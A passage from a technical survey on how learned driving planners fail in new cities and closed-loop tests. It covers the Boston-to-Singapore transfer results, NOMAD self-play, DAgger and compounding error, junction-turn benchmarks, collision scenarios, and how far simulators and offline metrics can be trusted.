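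The restriction slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary scenes. With six guesses allowed, the average distance of the best guess from the true path rose from 0.88 to 0.95 metres. On left U-turns, which the training data did not contain, the final error of the most likely forecast fell from 30.3 to 8.5 metres, but both models still missed every one of these turns under the benchmark's 2-metre standard.

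### From bent roads to real ones

HPTR's combined rate of 66% measures how often a search for a failure finds one, not how often predictors leave unfamiliar roads. It is higher than the rate for any one road shape, which was 29.5% for single turns, 51.5% for double turns and 61.0% for ripples, so it can't be an average over them. It presumably counts a scene as failed if any of its bends caused a departure. LaneGCN's figures have the same pattern, with 40%, 60% and 62% for the separate shapes and 66% for the search over all of them.

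The edited roads also differ from real ones. Shifting points sideways narrows the lanes where the road slants, by about 14% at 31 degrees. The vehicle's recorded past includes no early steering towards the bend, although a human driver would often have begun to turn. Junction layouts and lane counts stay the same, so tests on bent roads don't show how a model would handle its first roundabout.

Bahari and colleagues looked for real roads that resembled their generated bends. They took 20,000 random map squares from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico), retrieved the ones most similar to a generated scene, and ran LaneGCN on them. Its predictions left the road in some of them, including one on South Street in New York. These examples show that the failure can occur on real road layouts. They can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the search picked layouts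 that resembled known failures.

### Boston to Singapore on recorded scenes

Comparisons between whole cities are less controlled but closer to what an operator needs to know. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites UniTraj, a 2024 framework for comparing trajectory predictors, as evidence that even leading predictors trained on large datasets struggle in new cities. For planners, it cites work on RoCA, a method built on a Gaussian process, for the finding that distance error and collision rate rise substantially when a planner is used in a new city.

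Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the planner SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, which makes up 55.8% of the training set. They then tested it in open loop in three districts of Singapore, both as trained (zero-shot transfer) and with test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters during use, without labels.

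| Test area | Distance error, zero-shot | Distance error, adapted | Collision rate, zero-shot | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The distance from the human path roughly doubled in all three districts. Collision rates also rose, but unevenly. One-North's collision rate was more than four times Queenstown's, even though the two districts had nearly the same distance error.

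Some of the gap may come from an inflated result in Boston. If the Boston scenes follow the standard nuScenes split, SparseDrive had already trained on most of those streets. A fairer baseline would be its result in a part of Boston left out of its training data.

### How the adaptation works, and what it learns from

Fang and colleagues' method changes 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters, all of them scale and shift values in its normalisation layers. At each new frame it takes a step to reduce

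$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy},t}(\theta) + \lambda\, \lVert \hat{p}_t(\theta) - p_t \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how uncertain the model is about the objects it detects. For a detection with confidence $q$, it is $-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 0.5$ and zero at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. Reducing this term makes the model more confident, but it may also make the model more confident in wrong detections. The second term therefore checks the planning by comparing $\hat{p}_t$, the position that a plan from the previous frame gives for the present moment, with $p_t$, the car's actual position. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

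Small errors could build up over many such steps. To limit this, the method keeps the parameters close to a running average of their earlier values and undoes any step that does not reduce the second term. It also restores the original parameters at the start of each scene.

These gains may not carry over to a self-driving car. A human drove the car in nuScenes, so $p_t$ records what a human driver in Singapore did a moment ago, and the model adapts by learning from small amounts of local human driving. In a car that drives itself, $p_t$ would be the position it reached by following its own plan. The second term would then mostly measure how accurately the car follows its plans, and a plan that led smoothly onto the wrong side of the road would score well. Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in Bench2Drive, where adaptation raised the driving score of all five models, but those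 tests covered ten routes and used noisy camera images instead of a new city. Where several configurations of a model were available, the researchers reported the one that did best after adaptation.

### Why 0.51% is not a crash rate

The collision rate in the table is the share of plans that overlap another road user, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The car never carried out these plans. Planners on nuScenes make about two plans per second of recording, so if every overlap were a real crash, a car in Holland Village would crash about once every 100 seconds. In practice, a car replaces each plan with a new one almost immediately, and an open-loop test cannot show whether the new plan would avoid the obstacle.

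The Boston figure must also rest on a handful of plans at most, since 0.01% of even the full nuScenes set of about 40,000 labelled frames would be four. That is too few to support the claim that moving to Holland Village makes collisions 51 times more likely.

Another result from the same experiments shows how unstable such figures can be. Fang and colleagues selected the Singapore scenes with the strongest interactions between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. In these scenes, the unadapted planner's collision rate was 1.15% with clean images but 0.19% when the brightness was altered. This sixfold difference more plausibly comes from a few plans changing from a collision to no collision than from the altered brightness making the planner safer.

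Closed-loop percentages have a different denominator from the earlier figures, and there is no way to convert between them. In the Bench2Drive tests, the five models collided on 20% to 60% of the ten routes, even with clean images. These percentages aren't crash rates for ordinary driving either, because Bench2Drive's routes are deliberately difficult.

### Boston to Singapore with the policy in control

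*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports closed-loop tests in the same two cities. The researchers randomly drew 4,000 nine-second nuPlan scenarios per city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. They used behaviour cloning to train one policy on the Boston recordings and another on the Singapore recordings, then let each policy drive all the moving vehicles in the test scenes. As usual with nuPlan, the test assumes perfect perception. A vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal in the time available.

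| Policy cloned from | Success at home | Success in the other city | Success in the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

The 42% is the paper's headline figure for zero-shot transfer, but it has to be read alongside performance in the home city. The Boston policy already failed in 44% of cases in Boston, and it did 13.5 points worse in Singapore. The Singapore policy did 18.8 points worse in Boston. Both policies were weak to begin with, which the researchers attribute to the small number of recordings and to errors that build on one another. The experiment doesn't show whether a better-trained policy would lose more or less than this in a new city.

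### Practising on a map of the new city

The paper's own method, NOMAD, starts from the cloned Boston policy and trains it further in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map. This training uses no recordings of individual drivers in Singapore. A simple program places vehicles on the lanes, gives them speeds around the local limit and sets each one a goal further along the road. It creates eight practice scenes for each of the 3,200 training maps, or 25,600 in total.

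The policy then learns by self-play, which means that copies of it drive all the vehicles and it learns from the experience of every one. Each vehicle's reward at a time step is

$$r = 1.0\,[\text{goal}] - 0.75\,[\text{collision}] - 0.75\,[\text{off-road}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A policy trained on this reward alone could reach its goals in ways no human would, since the reward doesn't mention comfort or normal driving style. The full objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the Boston policy:

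$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi^0$ is the original Boston policy, $o_t$ is what a vehicle observes at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps, 90 in these scenes. The term $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. For an action $a$ it is the average of

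$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}.$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The ratio $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability before the update. Maximising the product of the two makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping removes any incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% in one update, which keeps learning stable.

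The second part of $J$ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the Boston policy steers right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, a new policy that reverses these probabilities has a divergence of $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. If the Boston policy had instead given each action a probability of 0.5, the same new policy would have a divergence of only 0.51. The penalty is therefore largest where the new policy gives a low probability to an action that the Boston policy strongly favored. The weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.08, and the researchers found that a smaller weight gives more success but less human-like driving, while a larger one does the reverse.

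After a billion steps of experience, which took 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor or the equivalent, the policy's success rate in Singapore was between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers tested. They also reported the failures by cause, as percentages of all test cases.

| Transfer | Policy | Off-road only | Collision only | Both | Ran out of time | All failures |
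|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Cloned | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20.5 | 57.7 |
| Boston to Singapore | NOMAD | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Singapore to Boston | Cloned | 18.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 33.3 | 63.3 |
| Singapore to Boston | NOMAD | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 13.6 |

Most of the gain in Singapore comes from staying on the road. Failures involving a road departure fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

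Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers ran the self-play in Boston instead and tested the resulting policy in Singapore, it did better than the cloned policy but much worse than NOMAD, so the gain depends on practicing on the target city's map. When they trained on the Singapore map without starting from the Boston policy, the success rate reached about 99%, but the driving was much less humanlike, so the Boston recordings contribute more to humanlike driving than to success.

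Surprisingly, a policy that first learned to imitate 3,200 recorded demonstrations from Singapore and was then trained in the same way did only modestly better than NOMAD.

### What the 90% measures

All the Singapore scenarios in nuPlan come from a single district, One-North, and the researchers split them at random, so NOMAD practised on the same road network it was later tested on. This is legitimate for its purpose, because an operator would have the map of a new city before driving there. But the 42% and the 90% measure different things. The 42% comes from a policy that had never driven on these streets, and the 90% from one that had driven on them many times in simulation. Neither figure shows how NOMAD would do in a part of Singapore missing from its map.

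The definition of success is also generous, since a vehicle only has to reach its goal in time, and the paper's simulator settings let it continue after a collision or after leaving the road. The failure table includes collisions only for vehicles that did not arrive, so the true number of collisions may be higher.

A replay of the human drivers' recorded motion scores 88.3%, which is lower than NOMAD's score. The simulator accepts only 256 values for each component of a movement, and rounding the human paths to those values pushes some of them away from their goals. Without the rounding, the replay succeeds every time, so NOMAD's higher score doesn't mean that it drives better than people.

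The generated traffic used for training was much easier than the recorded traffic used for testing. In a typical generated scene, every vehicle is moving and the nearest neighbour is 124 metres away, while in a typical recorded scene, half the vehicles are standing still and the nearest neighbour is 27 metres away. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly. This difference makes the result more convincing in one respect, because the researchers clearly did not tailor the training scenes to the test. But it also explains why the car becomes too cautious beside a row of parked vehicles, one of the failures they describe. The maps don't mark kerbside parking, so the generator could not put parked cars where they belong.

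The claim to need no local data also needs a small qualification, because the researchers estimated traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic and used the highest starting speed recorded in each area as a stand-in for its speed limit. They point out that both could come from public sources, but in this experiment they came from the dataset.

The simulator moves each vehicle directly to its next position and heading, without modelling tyres, steering or brakes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* states explicitly that it does not claim its results show readiness for the road.

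### Which difference between the cities does the damage?

Road geometry looks like the largest factor in the move from Boston to Singapore. More than a third of all test cases ended in a failure that involved leaving the road, and one of the paper's examples shows two cars drifting off a lane narrower than those in Boston. NOMAD also brought a large improvement between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities where people drive on the right. The driving side also stayed the same in the earlier experiment, where planners trained without Pittsburgh data lost about 11 points in that city.

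The mirrored-map results probably understate the danger of moving a policy to a city where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Flipping Singapore so that traffic keeps right recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 lost points, and flipping Boston recovered 1.5 of 18.8, so the change of side seems to explain little of the loss. But the measure ignores driving on the wrong side unless another vehicle is there, and the typical test scene has only three vehicles, so a car on the wrong side will often reach its goal without meeting one. The paper's examples include head-on collisions in both directions of transfer, caused by policies that kept to the side they had learned.

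Other traffic rules remain untested. The reward has no term for red lights, priority or speed limits, and a car could break all of these rules and still finish successfully.

The fitted distributions imply an average traffic density of about 0.8 vehicles per kilometre of lane in the Boston scenes and 0.45 in the Singapore ones. This difference may partly explain why the Singapore policy had collisions in 11.2% of test cases in Boston, while the Boston policy had them in 3.9% of cases in Singapore. Using a moderately wrong density estimate for NOMAD's practice scenes made almost no difference to success, but a badly wrong one clearly reduced it.

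Local habits are the hardest to study with self-play, because every other driver is a copy of the same policy and the car never meets anyone with different habits. The researchers checked for one form of this problem by mixing copies from five separate training runs, and the success rate stayed the same. But all five runs started from the same kind of cloned policy and used the same penalty, so their habits were probably alike. When the other vehicles instead followed the recorded paths of human drivers in Singapore, NOMAD still beat the cloned policy by a wide margin, but its success rate fell. The researchers suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that depend on other drivers responding in kind. Recorded vehicles can't respond, so the drop could come from unfamiliar local habits or from traffic that ignores the car.

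## Why do plans that score well on recorded scenes fail when the car drives itself?

Unfamiliar streets can't be the whole problem, because the cloned Boston policy often failed in Boston too. Another cause is compounding error, in which each mistake makes the next one more likely. This helps explain why a policy can score well on recorded scenes and then drive badly. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this discrepancy the open-loop to closed-loop gap.

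### How a small error grows

Suppose the policy steers slightly too little in a bend. The car is soon a few centimetres wide of where the human drivers were, and it points in a slightly different direction. The cameras now show a view that is rarer in the training data, so the next decision is likely to be a little worse. That moves the car further out, where the view is rarer still. Eventually the car reaches a position that no recording contains, and nothing in training has determined what the policy will do there. Errors can't build up this way in an open-loop test, because each new view comes from the recording, whatever the policy decided before.

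Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. A drive consists of $T$ decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every moment off the road. $J(\pi)$ is the total expected cost of driving with policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

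$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of making at least one mistake during the drive, which is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the worst case after the first mistake, in which the policy never recovers and incurs the maximum penalty at each of up to $T$ remaining steps.

For a 10-second drive with ten decisions per second, $T$ is 100. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, equivalent to being off the road for 10 of the 100 steps. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds raises the bound to 40. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) points out that a one-minute drive at 20 decisions per second contains 1,200 decisions. At the same error rate, the bound would be 1,440, which is more than the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

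The growth this bound allows does occur in some problems, but the bound doesn't predict what a particular policy will do. Kieto's small policy, trained by plain behaviour cloning, drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision, though this was observed informally, not measured. Its training drives began up to 3 degrees and 25 centimetres off the lane's line, so they included some examples of steering back, and a policy that can correct its mistakes avoids the worst case.

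### Collecting data where the policy goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
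4. After several rounds of this, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

The benefit is that the error rate now refers to states the policy itself reaches. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on those states, the bound becomes

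$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small, because the expert soon has the car back in its lane. If one wrong action can cause an unrecoverable crash, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the new bound is no better than the old one. With $u$ at 5, the 10-second drive has a bound of 0.5 instead of 10, and the 20-second drive has a bound of 1 instead of 40.

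Using the same $\epsilon$ for both methods favors DAgger, since the states a policy reaches through its own mistakes are often harder than the ones an expert visits. The full theorem for DAgger uses the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and adds a term that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. It also assumes unlimited examples in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have. For a modern planner, the theorem explains why DAgger should help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

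DAgger is awkward to use on a real road because an unfinished policy would have to make mistakes in traffic while a human expert, who isn't in control, indicates the right steering at every moment. In a simulator, a program that knows the map can act as the expert.

### 269 ordinary turns

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading planners can make a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. They used three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings and render new camera images from wherever the car has driven. The test included 99 turns from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey, and a human driver had made every one of them in the original recording.

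Scoring starts 20 metres before the junction and ends 5 metres past it. A model fails if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. The total excludes turns that end for an unrelated reason, such as another vehicle hitting the car.

The table gives the percentage of turns passed. An asterisk marks a model's home benchmark, the one its developers trained on or reported results for.

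| Driver | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3* |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66.0* | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2* | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Retrained openpilot | 88.5 | 75.9* | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| Replayed human drive | 94.6 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

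The first six models are released models and passed 36% of the turns on average. The last is Gao and colleagues' own. On NAVSIM, the four released models with scores there passed 86% to 95% of the turns, even though the rule was stricter and counted running a red light as a failure.

NAVSIM's turns are easier for several reasons. In about half of the 2,406 turning scenes, the car starts in the middle of the turn, so the model only has to continue the motion. When the turn is about to begin, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds and scores almost as well as one that turns. The overlap between NAVSIM's training and test streets may also help. In closed loop, the model also quickly loses the advantage of starting from a human driver's motion. Löwens and colleagues note that the recorded speed and acceleration are available only for the first plan, and after that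 the model has to work from its own.

The human figures come from a replay of the recorded drive, not from a person reacting to the simulation. On HUGSIM, the replay fails only by colliding with vehicles that the simulator added later. On Odyssey, it fails only because corners of the car extend beyond the mapped road, by at most 78 centimetres. On AlpaSim, the simulated scene was built from the same drive. The replay shows that the turns are possible, but it doesn't fairly measure how well people would do.

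Most failures had little to do with traffic. The released models left the road in 38% to 48% of their failed turns, depending on the simulator, and collided with other vehicles in about a tenth. Failures were also concentrated at junctions. On Odyssey, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the retrained openpilot passed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches.

The five models with a home benchmark passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two benchmarks. WA-JEPA and DrivoR weren't trained on scenes from HUGSIM, their home benchmark, but their developers may have chosen the versions that scored best on it. An operator who picks a planner by its published closed-loop score should therefore expect it to do worse in another simulator, and has little reason to expect better results on a new road.

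### What goes wrong inside the junction

In the HUGSIM simulator, Gao and colleagues tested models on every turn from eight slightly different starts. Seven starts were 25 metres before the junction. One of these was unmodified, and the others were shifted half a metre sideways, rotated by 3 degrees, or changed in speed by 1 metre per second. The eighth start was 40 metres before the junction. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns.

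The car's heading on the approach to the junction did little to predict which starts would fail. Ten metres before the junction, the heading in four starts out of five was within 2 degrees of the heading in starts that passed, but two in five of these still failed. The difference appeared inside the junction. In 82% of the pairs, the failing car's heading five metres past the entry was further from the human driver's than the passing car's was.

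To test whether heading errors cause failures, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry on turns that the model normally passed. When the car was rotated towards the inside of the bend, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the retrained openpilot failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the car was rotated towards the outside. For each model, rotating the car in the opposite direction caused no failures.

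Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs, but that is a much smaller disturbance than a 4-degree heading error, which puts the car 70 centimetres to the side if held for 10 metres. The experiment shows that a modest heading error can ruin a turn, but not whether an equally large position error would do the same.

They also tried the reverse on turns that had failed. Before each plan reached the controller, they rotated it by the car's current heading error relative to the human path. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, compared with 3 when the direction of the correction was random. No real car could use this method, because it requires knowing the path a human would have taken, but the result shows that many of the failed plans were almost right and needed a small, consistent correction.

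These results fit compounding error, but the car can fail without drifting far. Cars that failed were typically 23 to 52 centimetres from the recorded human path when they made their first wrong plan inside the junction, closer than the 81 to 86 centimetres typical on successful turns. Physical distance from that path is therefore a poor warning of this kind of failure.

Some models failed for reasons unrelated to accumulated error. WA-JEPA often drove straight through junctions where it was told to turn. At T-junctions, changing the instruction from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. It could apparently match the recorded driving without learning what the instruction meant, because the images and the car's motion already showed where the human was going. On 300 NAVSIM turns, it followed the human driver in 279 even when told to go straight.

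DrivoR had a similar problem with speed. In the recordings, drivers have usually slowed down by the time they turn, and DrivoR followed turn instructions reliably only at low speed. Gao and colleagues retested it on 110 turns it had missed, feeding it a false speed of 2 metres per second. It then started 63 of the turns and completed 33.

### Training on the car's own mistakes

Gao and colleagues also tested whether DAgger could teach a model to turn. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. This model is not designed for turns at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained only 5% of the parameters.

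Training on recorded human driving raised the share of AlpaSim turns the policy passed from 19% to 51%. The policy then drove in 719 AlpaSim training scenes, none used for testing, while a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the human driver's lane position. Training also included one round of data from nuPlan scenes. After this closed-loop stage, the policy passed 76% of AlpaSim turns. Over the two stages, its pass rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

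The closed-loop stage also added a rule-based layer that controls speed, which could have caused the gain. Removing this layer lowered the general AlpaSim score but made no clear difference to the turns. Removing the examples labelled from the policy's own states lowered performance by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators, so those examples contributed to the gain.

The gains outside AlpaSim need some qualification. Sixty-eight of Odyssey's 100 scenes overlap with recordings used to train the policy. The researchers found no measurable advantage on those scenes, but their test could have detected only a large one. Much of the policy's lead on Odyssey comes from reaching junctions that other models never reached. On the 46 turns that every model reached, it came fifth of seven, although the differences were too small to be conclusive. It also came fifth on HUGSIM.

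Recovery data is a more direct remedy for small errors at junctions. The researchers pushed the car off its line on purpose and taught it to return. The resulting policy recovered in 23 of 27 turns with an artificial push, compared with 14 for a control trained for equally long without the new data. But on turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any simulator, and it scored 17 points lower on HUGSIM.

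The new policy seems to have learned to follow the route line it receives as input, which was accurate during the recovery training. Odyssey's route line often lies metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the new policy drove only 2 cleanly with Odyssey's route line, but 11 with an accurate one.

Training with deliberately inaccurate routes raised the pass rate on Odyssey by 8 to 9 points. A control version trained for just as long on the old data made most of the same gain, so the improvement came mainly from the extra training.

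### Collisions the car could have avoided

The turning tests deliberately leave out most traffic problems. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) instead puts planners on course for a collision, following the European programme that crash-tests new cars. It uses 14 nuScenes recordings, edited so the car would hit another vehicle in about four seconds unless it changed speed or direction. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. Each scenario runs 100 times with small variations.

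A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is what the impact speed would have been without any reaction. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

The tests covered two planners, UniAD and VAD, with and without an extra step that moves the planned path away from where the model predicts other vehicles will be. The baseline was a simple rule that keeps the speed constant and brakes if the model detects something in the car's path less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

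| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD with extra step | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with extra step | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.7 |

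The braking rule used the planners' own detections and avoided more than 90% of the collisions with stationary vehicles, so the networks evidently detected the obstacles but still planned paths into them. Compounding error explains at most a small part of these failures, because the danger was present from the start. NuScenes recordings contain no collisions, so the networks had little opportunity to learn an emergency manoeuvre.

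Gao and colleagues cite these results as collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD. The 89% figure is slightly unfair to UniAD, because its published version, unlike VAD's, includes the extra step and collided in 69% of runs.

Later work improved on these figures by training with artificial dangerous scenes. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. The two papers start from very different rates for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, so their set-ups must differ, and only the changes within each paper are informative.

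NavSafe-∞, a benchmark by Bao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of dangerous events, with 280 scenarios in 28 categories. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases there, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. The best policy may be far from typical, since *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives a success rate of 29.4% for another learned planner, ReCogDrive-IL.

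The rule-based planner's 19-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing what inputs each planner received. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that the leading rule-based and hybrid planners on nuPlan receive the true positions of other road users. If the rule-based planner on NavSafe-∞ also received them, part of its lead comes from perfect perception rather than better decisions.

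### How far can the simulators be trusted?

Unrealistic images seem unlikely to be the main cause of failure in these tests. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran UniAD and VAD on real images and on rendered versions of the same scenes. UniAD's average error over three seconds was 1.16 metres on real images and 1.24 on rendered ones, and its detection score barely changed. VAD's performance dropped slightly more. In the collision scenarios, the models usually detected the vehicle they were about to hit.

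Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison of real and rendered images on AlpaSim. Of the 182 plans that garage made inside junctions, 4 were wrong on one kind of image and 5 on the other. Both comparisons used positions on the recorded path, where a reconstruction is most accurate. Ljungbergh and colleagues acknowledge that their images develop visible faults when the car moves far from that path or very close to an object. Closed-loop tests are meant to examine those situations, but there are no real photographs of them to compare with the rendered images.

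The simulated behaviour of other road users is a larger concern. In NeuroNCAP, the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the car does, and there are no pedestrians because the renderer can't deform a moving body. AlpaSim replays recorded traffic, so vehicles behind the car often hit it when it drives cautiously. HUGSIM adds vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers towards the car to hit it. The replayed human drive scores 0.88 on HUGSIM without added vehicles and 0.15 with them. Garage and WA-JEPA have the same overall HUGSIM score, 0.46, even though one passes 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

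*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes the traffic in NavSafe-∞ as semi-reactive and notes that the benchmark excludes runs that fail its validity checks. This sensibly avoids penalizing a planner for an impossible situation, but planners may then be scored on different sets of runs.

Even the software that turns a plan into steering commands can change the outcome. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's, their policy passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before. They also found and corrected several faults in the simulators, including one that made HUGSIM's controller misread the car's intended heading.

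Ljungbergh and colleagues call passing their benchmark a necessary but not sufficient condition for good driving, and it is reasonable to treat all of these simulators the same way. A planner that can't avoid a parked car it has detected in simulation has a real defect, but passing shows only that it avoided the failures the simulator can represent. None of these checks compares a simulated drive with a real one by the same policy on the same street, so the pass rates can't be converted into accident rates.

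### Can recorded scenes predict closed-loop driving?

Closed-loop tests are slow, so it would be useful to predict their results from recordings, but the existing measures for this are unreliable. *CriticalScenes* produced a version of SparseDrive that was safer than the original but further from the human path. In *Model-Aware Generation*, three rival training methods gave DiffusionDrive a better open-loop collision score than the paper's own method did, but more collisions in closed loop.

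Improving plans by an open-loop standard can still help slightly. *Early Readability* added a component to ReCogDrive-IL that was trained to score plans only by their open-loop quality. The model's success rate on NavSafe-∞ rose from 29.4% to 31.1%, or about five more scenarios out of 280. When the paper applied the same idea to Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, the car left the road less often but collided slightly more often.

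A model with a high open-loop score can still drive well. *DriveZero* (2026) claims the first camera-based model to beat the human drivers' score on NAVSIM and the strongest zero-shot result on HUGSIM. Its model trained only on recorded frames, with guidance from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. But HUGSIM's overall score is a weak measure of how well a model turns, and Gao and colleagues couldn't include the model in their test because its code wasn't available.

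Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tried to build a better predictor. They first compared offline errors with closed-loop results on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. They suspected that an ordinary average hides the errors that matter, since most of a recording is uneventful. Their measure therefore gives more weight to moments when the model is unsure:

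$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_i^{\gamma}\, \mathcal{L}_t(a_i, \pi_\theta(o_i))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is an ordinary error, such as the squared difference in steering between the policy's action and the human's action $a_i$. To get the uncertainty $u_i$, they run the model several times on the same observation $o_i$, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. The exponent $\gamma$ controls the influence of uncertainty, and the weights $\beta_t$ combine several kinds of error. With $\gamma$ at 1, a steering error counts four times as much where the variance is 0.04 as where it is 0.01.

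This improved the correlation with closed-loop results by more than 13% over earlier offline measures. The improvement was larger on a small remote-controlled car, which drove a real route with five turns and three crossing pedestrians. That is useful evidence from outside a simulator, though a model car is very different from a road vehicle in traffic. The weights $\beta_t$ must also be optimised, presumably against policies whose closed-loop results are already known, so they may need adjusting for a new city or type of planner.

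Weighting can only magnify errors that the model makes on the recorded scenes. WA-JEPA ignores its instructions but still turns correctly in nearly all of these scenes, so there is almost no error to magnify.

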